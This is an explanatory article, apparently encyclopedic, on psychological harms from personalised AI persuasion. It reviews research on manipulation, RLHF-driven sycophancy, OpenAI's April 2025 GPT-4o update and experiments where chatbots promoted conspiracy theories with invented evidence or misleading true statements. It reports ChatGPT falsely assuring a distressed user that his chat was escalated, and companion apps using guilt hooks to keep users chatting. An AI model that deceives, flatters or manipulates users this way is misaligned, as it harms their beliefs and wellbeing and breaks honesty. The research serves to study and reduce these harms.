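# Psychological harms of personalised persuasive content generated by AI systems

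## What adaptive persuasive content is and what counts as psychological harm

Adaptive persuasive content is text, speech or imagery that an AI system generates during use in order to change what a person believes or does, and that it adjusts as the person reacts. Most of it comes from chatbots, including general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which firms market as friends or partners. Research on psychological harm from such content mainly concerns false beliefs, emotional arousal and emotional dependence.

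An exchange from 2025 shows this adaptation. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged a user, Allan Brooks, to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened, he wrote that OpenAI needed to hear of it immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation internally for review. Brooks was sceptical and pressed the point, and ChatGPT then gave a more technical assurance that his language of distress "automatically triggers" a "critical internal system-level moderation flag". Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, went through more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission and counts these assurances among a series of false promises.

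Both replies were persuasion, which is influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. They were also manipulation, which is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, because they gave false information about the product. The second reply was adaptive content because the software generated it in response to the user's reaction. Personalisation is the broader practice of changing output according to what a system knows or infers about one user, whether that information is new or comes from an old profile.

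A railway that wants drivers to take the train could advertise in three ways. A poster would promote speed to everyone. Targeted advertisements would be written in advance in several versions, promoting speed to people in a hurry and a smaller carbon footprint to people who worry about the climate. A chatbot could start with speed, then respond to the objection that the station is too far from the user's office by generating a sentence about folding bicycles for that user alone. The appeal can change several times. In a sample dialogue from *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), one colleague wants another to drop fashion trends as the subject of a presentation. As she keeps objecting, he moves from relevance to expert opinion to a figure for economic growth.

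El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, argue that this creates a new kind of risk. A system can adjust its strategy in real time, and over a long conversation it can influence a person in steps too small to notice. Nobody reviews most of these conversations. An investigator can obtain the railway's poster and, with some effort, every version of its targeted advertisement, but the mention of folding bicycles appears only in one user's chat log.

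### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. Process harm is the wrong done by a manipulative attempt itself, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm is the damage that follows when a person's beliefs, feelings or behaviour change for the worse. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm because it fails to respect the person's capacity to decide, while rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, involves none. Either can lead to outcome harm. Good arguments for a healthier diet, for example, may trigger an eating disorder. Brooks suffered process harm from the first false promise even though he doubted it. Outcome harm would have required a further effect, such as his giving up on reaching OpenAI by another route.

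Whether harm is defined by process or by outcome matters in practice. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, point out that the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They want process harm measured as well, because a developer testing a model before release can observe its behaviour far more reliably than its eventual effects. Their experiments tracked the two separately, and more manipulation did not consistently produce more change in people.

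Persuasion often does people good, and customers seek it out from educational coaches and weight-management services. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a conversation in which a user doubted that burning jet fuel could have melted the steel of the World Trade Center. GPT-4 replied that steel loses about half its strength well below its melting point. The conversation comes from an experiment with 2,190 participants, in which belief in conspiracy theories fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later.

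The framework can answer much of this objection, since facts and reasons carry no process harm. It has more trouble with persuasion that mixes reasons with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body, and they concede that the two methods are hard to separate in practice. They regard manipulation as a wrong that other considerations can sometimes outweigh, so a client who becomes healthier through shame has still been wronged. Outcomes are also hard to classify, because the same advice can affect readers differently. Advice to count calories can help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight, so a list of harmful sentences would not catch this kind of harm.

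Definitions also differ on whether persuasion with a hidden aim counts as manipulation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot was told to conceal its persuasive goal and rely on new, relevant information. If the information is accurate, this seems to fit El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues, however, make transparent goals part of rational persuasion, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats an undisclosed objective as a critical mark of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says only that manipulation is often covert. The experiment lends some support to the stricter view, because telling people about the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its persuasive effect, evidently because people weigh the same kind of information differently when they know why they are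 getting it.

### Mechanisms, and how harmful each one is

El-Sayed and colleagues also use a literature review and workshops with academics to list the psychological mechanisms through which a system can persuade, and they rank these mechanisms by risk of process harm.

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | False expertise, posing as a human | Higher |
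| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, guilt, threats | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Speaking as "I", simulated feelings, a human face | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring, agreeing with the user regardless of the facts | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, decoy options, selective facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to views or mood | Lower |

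Personalisation ranks lowest, on the reasoning that a true argument chosen to suit one listener leaves that listener's judgement intact and may even be a courtesy. It becomes dangerous when combined with other techniques, for instance when a system directs fearmongering at somebody prone to anxiety. The ranking reflects expert judgement about process harm, not measured injuries, and El-Sayed and colleagues call it inexact.

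Their taxonomy of outcomes lists eight kinds of harm: economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy. Psychological harm means a negative impact on mental and emotional well-being. Their example is a mental health chatbot that keeps agreeing with a user that nobody understands them, and the user then never seeks professional help. False beliefs, arousal and dependence are not confined to this category. Growing reliance on AI for important life choices, for example, appears under autonomy. But all three are psychological in a wider sense, because the damage begins with what a person thinks, feels or needs.

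### When a belief, a feeling or a habit becomes a harm

Most false beliefs do little damage, such as a wrong answer to a trivia question picked up from a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues count a change of belief or behaviour as outcome harm only if it works against the person's own interests, as when confidence in a mistaken treatment plan keeps a patient from effective care. ChatGPT also led Brooks to believe that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die, and anyone who acted on that belief could be killed.

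Emotional arousal is the intensity of an emotional state, pleasant or unpleasant, felt and shown in the body. It is not harmful in itself. People watch horror films for it, and El-Sayed and colleagues hold that good deliberation takes relevant feelings into account. Arousal becomes a harm when the distress outlasts the event that caused it, or when a system stirs up feeling to override what the person had decided. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found the second pattern in companion apps, which responded to 37% of 1,200 farewells with a guilt appeal, a teaser or a similar hook. GPT-4o wrote the users' side of those chats, so the figure measures the apps' behaviour, not how people felt. In separate experiments with human participants, such hooks prolonged the chat through curiosity and anger, not enjoyment.

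Emotional dependence means needing a system for comfort or company to a degree that causes distress or displaces other relationships. Frequent use alone is not dependence. A programmer may consult a chatbot every day and not miss it on holiday. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, in which the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity. They describe clinical dependence much more narrowly, as involving craving, submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly a million of the 700 million it had at the time, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in their chats, which are not enough for a diagnosis.

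Each of these harms can contribute to the others. If an AI companion convinces its user that nobody else cares about them as much, that belief is probably false and makes dependence more likely. Bengio and colleagues expect that growing attachment could in turn increase a system's influence over what people believe. The evidence for such links is still thin. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), chatbots with eight personality styles invited people to give to charity. Personality style did not significantly affect whether people donated, but people who reported more arousal, trust and closeness to the bot donated more. Those feelings may have led people to give more, or generous people may warm more readily to a charity's chatbot, and the correlation does not show which explanation is right.

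### How researchers measure an effect

A randomised trial can separate them. Researchers randomly assign people either to use the chatbot or to join a control group, which goes without it or gets a standard alternative. Because the groups are otherwise alike on average, the chatbot caused any later difference beyond what chance would produce.

Cohen's d is a common measure of the difference between two groups for outcomes on a scale. It is the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores scatter. If people who used a companion app average 44 on a 100-point loneliness scale, the control group averages 40, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. A small d may mean that everyone became slightly lonelier or that a few people became much lonelier,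 and readers cannot tell which from d alone.

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often use an odds ratio. Akbulut and colleagues studied people who initially disagreed with the policy position an AI model was instructed to argue. After a conversation with the model, 232 changed sides and 276 did not, which gives odds of 0.84. In the control group, who read cards arguing a case, 174 changed sides and 379 did not, which gives odds of 0.46. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of 1.83, where 1 would mean no difference. The shares who switched were 46% and 31%, so people were about one and a half times as likely to switch after a conversation, not 1.83 times. Because the cards were also persuasive, the ratio measures what the conversation added to written arguments, not the whole effect of being argued with.

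### Laboratory effects and real-world evidence

Bengio and colleagues provide the broadest assessment of such studies. Their report drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries, and on evidence published before December 2025. They judge that conversations with AI systems measurably change people's beliefs in the laboratory, often at least as much as conversations with non-expert humans do. In one experiment on trivia questions, talking to an AI system moved people's beliefs about the right answer by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for talking to a person. In another, with 76,977 participants, beliefs on policy issues shifted by 12 points.

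Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on AI persuasion outside the laboratory. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own systems found little sign that people widely shared the output. Effects may be weaker in ordinary life because a message must first reach its audience, people have more to lose by being wrong than they do in a survey, and opposing messages compete with it. Bengio and colleagues also see no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition, and they describe findings on AI companions as early and mixed.

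Limited evidence is a weak basis for reassurance, since outside researchers rarely get access to real conversations and few studies follow users for long. The persuasion experiments in the report range from a single static text to half an hour of interaction, while Brooks's conversation went on for weeks. As Akbulut and colleagues note, researchers cannot ethically justify inducing real harm in participants, so randomised trials are least able to examine the most serious outcomes.

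## How an AI system adapts to one person, and how much that adds to its influence

An AI system adapts to its user by taking in information about the person, generating a reply, and taking in the person's reaction before it generates the next one. In the largest controlled experiments, personal information has made the replies only a little more persuasive, which is much less than many people assume. Persuasiveness has depended more on what developers train the system to achieve and how many claims it includes in an argument.

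### The adaptation loop

An AI system can adapt to a user by drawing on information from several sources. A profile holds details entered in advance, such as the user's age, politics or preferred tone. Stored memory holds information kept from earlier conversations, for example as a summary of each one. The current conversation supplies the user's own words, including any objections. The system may also infer things the user never stated, such as a bad mood from curt replies. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, warn that profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when a system infers a person's traits than when the person states them.

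AI systems can also adapt to readings from a person's body. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people virtual-reality headsets with built-in heart-rate and pupil sensors. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the model received the readings at every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. Participants did not know this during their first two conversations, in which they rated the sensing chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Across all conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 with sensing and 12 of 46 without. The sample is small, and the ordinary chatbot lacked the instructions as well as the readings. The sensing chatbot also asked fewer questions, and a more assertive style may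 have persuaded people without any insight into their mood.

A language model then turns such inputs into a reply one word at a time. The probability of each word, w_t, depends on the words before it, w_<t, which Kirk and colleagues write as p(w_t | w_<t). In a personalised system the probability also depends on U_i, the data about user i, and becomes p(w_t | w_<t, U_i). The simplest way to supply those data is to paste them into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it replies. Developers can also fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples) or connect it to a store of personal files that it can search. Another option is to have the model draft several replies and use a reward model, a second model that scores replies, to pick one.

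Giving a chatbot data about a user may change its replies very little without an instruction to use the data. Before their main experiment, Wei and colleagues asked four researchers to judge whether a chatbot's replies adapted to the user's emotion. The judges saw adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the prompt contained both the readings and an instruction to use them, but in only 7 of 252 when it contained the readings without the instruction. A list of the data a company stores about its users is therefore weak evidence of how its chatbot uses that data.

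An AI system can adapt to a user's reactions over different timescales. Within a conversation, it can use the user's next message within seconds. It may also store a detail from that message in memory and use it in a conversation a month later. If the company collects ratings for training, one user's thumbs-up also helps to shape a later version of the model, which changes how it behaves towards all users.

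### The same policy under different rewards

Engineers describe such a system as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible reply. Call the conversation so far h, the data about the user u and the reply y. The policy is then π(y | h, u), and training adjusts it to solve

maximise over π: E[ R(h, u, y) ], with y drawn from π(y | h, u).

The reward R scores the reply with a number, and E is the average over many users and conversations. After each reply, the user's reaction is added to h, u may change, and the policy picks the next reply. In practice, companies combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the factors the company considers.

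The choice of reward changes a system's behaviour even if the user data stay the same. Suppose a user has just told the railway's chatbot that the station is too far from their office. If R is approval, measured as the chance of a thumbs-up, the best reply may be to agree that driving makes more sense. If R is continued use, measured as whether the user sends another message, the chatbot does better by mentioning a trick that regular commuters know and leaving it unexplained. The hooks that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when users said goodbye to companion apps would score well on this measure, whatever led the apps to produce them. If R is persuasion, measured as the change in the user's willingness to take the train, the best reply may be to suggest the folding bicycle. It may also be to give a false journey time, if the user believes it, because this reward does not depend on whether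 the reply is true.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 political conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made openly available models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, moved opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, which matched or exceeded the effect of a much larger version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the selection to make much difference.

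### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. It can arise even when nobody asks for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training chatbots, people compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

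*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) is one of several papers that build on an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from the AI company Anthropic. It recounts that raters in those data were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and that training models towards such preferences sometimes led them to agree with the user at the expense of truth.

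*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how the tilt grows. The analysis covers the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired choices, in which the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward that the reward model learns. Take two replies of equal quality, of which only one endorses the user's belief. If raters choose the endorsing reply 60% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, in its favour. Training then makes high-reward replies more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. At the optimum, the odds of the endorsing reply are e^(0.405/β) times what they were, where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1 the multiplier is about 58, and a model that used to endorse the user half the time would do so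 about 98% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, but the mechanism is general: a mild preference among raters can become near-uniform behaviour in the model.

To a first approximation, sycophancy rises whenever replies that endorse the user's view earn a higher average reward than other replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports that such gaps were common in computational experiments and that behaviour drifted in every configuration. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

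Closer checks on the raters may not help. A common check is to look for raters who disagree with their colleagues. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this does not remove a bias that shared working conditions cause in many raters at once. Such a check would presumably also miss a shared preference for responses that express agreement.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

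On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

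OpenAI's tests before the launch did not stop the sycophantic version from being released. The model generally did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI gave their response more weight than that of some expert testers, who said the model felt slightly off. The trial was very unlikely to catch the problem because its measures included thumbs-up clicks and patterns of use, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well on those.

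By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI called its fuller explanation an early assessment. It includes no test that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs-up signal contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A model can side with a user's belief only if it has some clue to what that belief is, and memory supplies beliefs that the current message leaves out.

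### What personal data add to persuasion

Early experiments with advertisements encouraged the idea that personalisation would make AI much more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write short messages for people with particular personalities or moral outlooks. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants in total, 20 of the 33 effects tested were significant in the expected direction. Extraverts, for example, tended to prefer an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts.

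Most of these tests compared a message matched to the recipient with one meant for a different sort of person. Any difference could arise because the match attracts people or because the mismatch puts them off. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) gives some reason to suspect the mismatch. In its two studies of donation appeals, messages tailored to the wrong person consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one.

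Matz and colleagues compared personalised with generic messages in their last study. They already had personality scores for the 297 participants, who rated both kinds of advertisement for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers. Participants found the personalised Rome advertisement more persuasive (d = 0.16), and it raised the amount they said they would pay for the trip by $58 (d = 0.19). For the sneakers, neither difference was significant.

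Ratings of persuasiveness are a doubtful guide to how much people's opinions change. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also relied on such ratings in its first experiments, in which 440 and then 804 people judged real political advertisements. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, measured both ratings and opinions. In their 2025 experiment, 1,000 British adults spent three to five minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot a stance and an extroverted or introverted manner, so chance determined whether it agreed with a participant. People found a chatbot that shared their opinion more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, but their opinions moved more when it disagreed with them. A matching personality had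 weak effects or none, and introverts liked the introverted chatbot less than extroverts did.

Part of that movement may have little to do with the chatbot. People who already agree have less reason to change their views, and people who give a strong opinion once tend to give a milder one the next time, regardless of whom they talk to in between. The experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, so the size of this drift is unknown. Even so, the result suggests that the replies people approve of differ from the ones that persuade them. A chatbot trained for approval will tend to tell people what they already think, which could entrench a false belief but is a poor way to change anyone's mind.

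Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, measured the opinions of 900 people in the United States before and after live debates lasting about ten minutes. Each person debated either GPT-4 or another participant on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human who didn't have them.

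The 81% combines the advantage of a machine over a human with the advantage of having personal facts. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with those facts to GPT-4 without them. The article originally reported a significant difference between the two (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim after a calculation error was found. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (P = 0.07). About 150 debates in each group were too few to tell whether the true effect is zero or large. Hardly any other experiments existed to settle the question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly implemented personalisation.

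Hackenburg and colleagues ran the study that Bengio and colleagues cite, which later appeared in *Science*. Its 76,977 participants were enough to detect a small effect. In three experiments, British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 models. The researchers personalised the chatbots in three ways. They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that also included details such as age and party, or gave all these data to the reward model that picked the replies. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), less than other changes to the chatbots did, and no method of personalisation added more than one point.

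| Change to the system | Added shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal data, average of three methods | 0.4 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Persuasion reward model, openly available models | 2.3 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| GPT-4o as trained in March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |

The average conversation in these experiments moved opinions by 9.4 points. On these figures, a rule barring chatbots from using personal data would barely reduce how persuasive they are in a single political conversation.

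The most persuasive chatbots made the most checkable claims, and a larger share of those claims were wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, opinions moved by 15.9 points and about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A search-enabled AI model graded the claims, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (r = 0.84).

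The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem more like a by-product of making many claims in a short time. Listeners may still believe the false claims, whether or not those claims helped persuade them.

### Five days with a personalised adviser

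A personalised system that remembers its user might gain closeness, confidences or trust over time, as well as change an opinion in one sitting. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*. Participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Everyone first completed a long questionnaire about their personality, circumstances and interests. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no personal information, one with a summary of the questionnaire, or one with a growing summary of its earlier conversations with them. The 992 people who finished the trial rated the survey-based chatbot (d = 0.79) and the memory-based one (d = 0.67) as much more personalised than the control.

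Participants in all groups felt closer to the chatbot with each session (d = 0.19 per session). Personalisation affected neither how close they felt nor how quickly that closeness grew. The chatbot also came to seem more competent and useful, at a similar rate in all groups. The researchers attribute these trends mainly to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but the topic also changed each day and may have contributed. Personalisation also did not affect regret about sharing information, or how many impossible suggestions people accepted from the AI in a final task about new uses for a household item.

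After the first session, personalisation had made people in the memory group (d = −0.35) and the survey group (d = −0.41) less willing to take the chatbot's advice than people in the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a chatbot intrusive if it seems to know them too soon. But on the first day the memory chatbot had no memories, only instructions on how to personalise, so the instructions themselves may have put people off. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group. It rose faster in the survey group than in the control group, and the estimated gap between them had roughly halved by the fifth day.

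Memory may also have drawn out more personal information. People in the memory group did not describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate than others did, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster. Their average count was 3.34, against 3.04 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. If the effect is real, memory and disclosure would reinforce each other, because each new detail can go into the next day's summary. The memory group also accepted somewhat more of the AI's plausible suggestions in the final task (d = 0.17), but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could be due to chance.

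After five days, people in the trial's control and memory groups were less comfortable than before about seeking advice from acquaintances, friends and experts. The survey group showed no such drop for friends and experts. Its comfort with experts was higher than the control group's at the end (d = 0.29), while the difference for friends (d = 0.25) was not significant after correction. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire seems like a machine and so does not replace a human adviser, whereas one that recalls earlier conversations seems like a person. This does not easily explain why comfort also fell in the control group, whose chatbot remembered nothing.

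By the end, participants as a whole also approved more of seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots. But final approval of seeking advice was lower in the memory group (d = −0.23) and the survey group (d = −0.16) than in the control group, the opposite of what one would expect if personalisation made chatbots more appealing.

These null results apply to a model whose instructions restrained it. In a pilot, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so the researchers rewrote its instructions in all groups to stop this. They also told it not to speculate about the user beyond the information it had. They designed the trial to detect effects of about d = 0.3, so it could easily have missed much smaller ones. Still, an earlier trial that varied a chatbot's access to past chats also found no effect on social and emotional health.

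### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement between experiments comes from what they compared. Personalised messages look powerful when compared with messages written for somebody else, as does personalised GPT-4 when compared with a human debater. The advantage shrinks or becomes hard to detect when the comparison is with the same model without the personal data, which is the only one of these comparisons that isolates what the data add.

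Even so, the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found are only part of the effect of adapting to a person, because their control chatbot also adapted by answering participants' objections. A man who opposes a tax because he fears for his pension will probably say so in his first or second message, and a profile that mentioned his age would then add little. The larger gap between a conversation and a written message includes the effect of this kind of adaptation, but the conversations also lasted longer and could hold more claims. To separate these causes, researchers would need a chatbot that talks for as long and makes as many claims but ignores what the user says.

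The experiments also gave their systems different kinds of information about each person. Age and party membership are weak clues to what would convince an individual. A record of someone's fears and private quarrels, or signs of how they feel at that moment, might be far more useful. Wei and colleagues found a large effect with signs of current feeling, but they tested only 24 people, and their comparison also changed the chatbot's instructions. How a system uses its data also matters, since the questionnaire and the memories in the DeepMind trial had different effects on disclosure and on comfort with human advisers.

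The largest gap in the evidence concerns long-term use. The persuasion experiments used one message or a few short conversations, and the DeepMind trial lasted five days. A chatbot has little stored memory to draw on in a first conversation and more after a year of them, so short trials may understate the effect of memory. They may also overstate it, if people tire of a chatbot that keeps bringing up their past. The averages could also hide differences between people, because a mean gain of 0.43 points could result from nearly everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving a great deal.

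## False beliefs and false memories after a single conversation

In experiments, conversations of five to ten minutes have made people markedly more confident in conspiracy theories, and most of the AI systems tested were about as good at promoting these theories as at debunking them. Other experiments have used chatbots and AI-edited images to add false details to people's memories. In most of this research the model was following instructions to mislead, so the findings are better evidence of what these systems can do than of how often they do it in ordinary use.

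### How one conversation can create a false belief

A participant in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to argue that the theory was true, and it did so with invented evidence. The participant went from tentative concern to calling on people to stand up to those in power, and their confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims.

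In the paper's first three experiments, GPT-4o made about a dozen substantive, checkable claims per conversation, and the typical conversation lasted less than six minutes. Participants could hardly have checked these claims during the conversation, so they would have had trouble telling an invented statistic from a real one.

A model can also mislead people using only true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. For example, to support the theory that the moon landings were staged, a model could mention that NASA probably erased its original recordings of the first moonwalk but leave out that copies of the broadcast survive. Fact-checking each statement would reveal no errors.

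A conversation also lets the model choose evidence that addresses the person's own doubts. Participants first described the theory in their own words, and the model received that description as the opening message.

Participants who trusted AI more were more easily persuaded in either direction, while frequent users of AI were less easily persuaded. Political views, religiosity and age had no reliable association with susceptibility. In the first experiment, people trusted generative AI more even after it had misled them. Their trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the model promoted a theory and by 0.37 after it debunked one. People in the first two experiments also rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger. But in the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, ratings and trust were higher after debunking, so it is unclear which kind of chatbot people rate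 more highly and trust more.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Across the four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated their confidence between 25 and 75 out of 100 could take part, so their confidence could rise or fall. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

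| Model | Change in belief when promoting, in points | Change in belief when debunking, in points | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

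GPT-4o's standard safeguards made little difference. The ordinary version tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to, as often as the version without safeguards. With both versions, promotion and debunking moved the average belief by similar amounts. But in the first experiment, debunking shifted the beliefs of 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion. Promotion persuaded many people that a theory might be partly true, whereas debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon theirs.

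In the third experiment, the researchers no longer let the model invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the effect of promotion by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as strong as before. Part of the reduction came from the about 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o did not argue for the theory. In these conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, promotion was 64% as effective as in the second experiment.

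Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, probably explains much of the remaining effect. Even in the second experiment, where the model was free to lie, the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations raised belief by 11.5 points. Models that made more false claims were not clearly more persuasive. The share of false claims was about twice as high for Gemini 3 Pro as for Claude Opus 4.6, but Gemini changed people's beliefs less. Instructing a model to be accurate helps, but someone who wants to mislead people can leave that instruction out of the prompt.

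GPT-5.2 needed no such instruction. In the fourth experiment, it had the same permission to invent evidence as the other models but tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and sometimes it refused outright. Among people assigned to the promoting version, belief fell by 14 points, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. A developer can evidently build a capable model that mostly resists this misuse, though three of the four in the experiment had not.

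Correction more than reversed the effect of promotion. In the first experiment, it reduced belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where people had started. With standard GPT-4o, people ended 3.2 points below their starting point. However, the correction had three advantages that a person misled by a chatbot at home would not get: it followed within minutes, it opened with a written warning that the AI might have used fabricated information, and the correcting model had the full transcript of the first conversation.

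People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share them. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by about 9 points, narrowly missing statistical significance in each case. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may fear that spreading something false would damage their reputation. This caution is good for public debate but does little to help people who now privately hold the belief.

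### Debunking while the facts are still coming in

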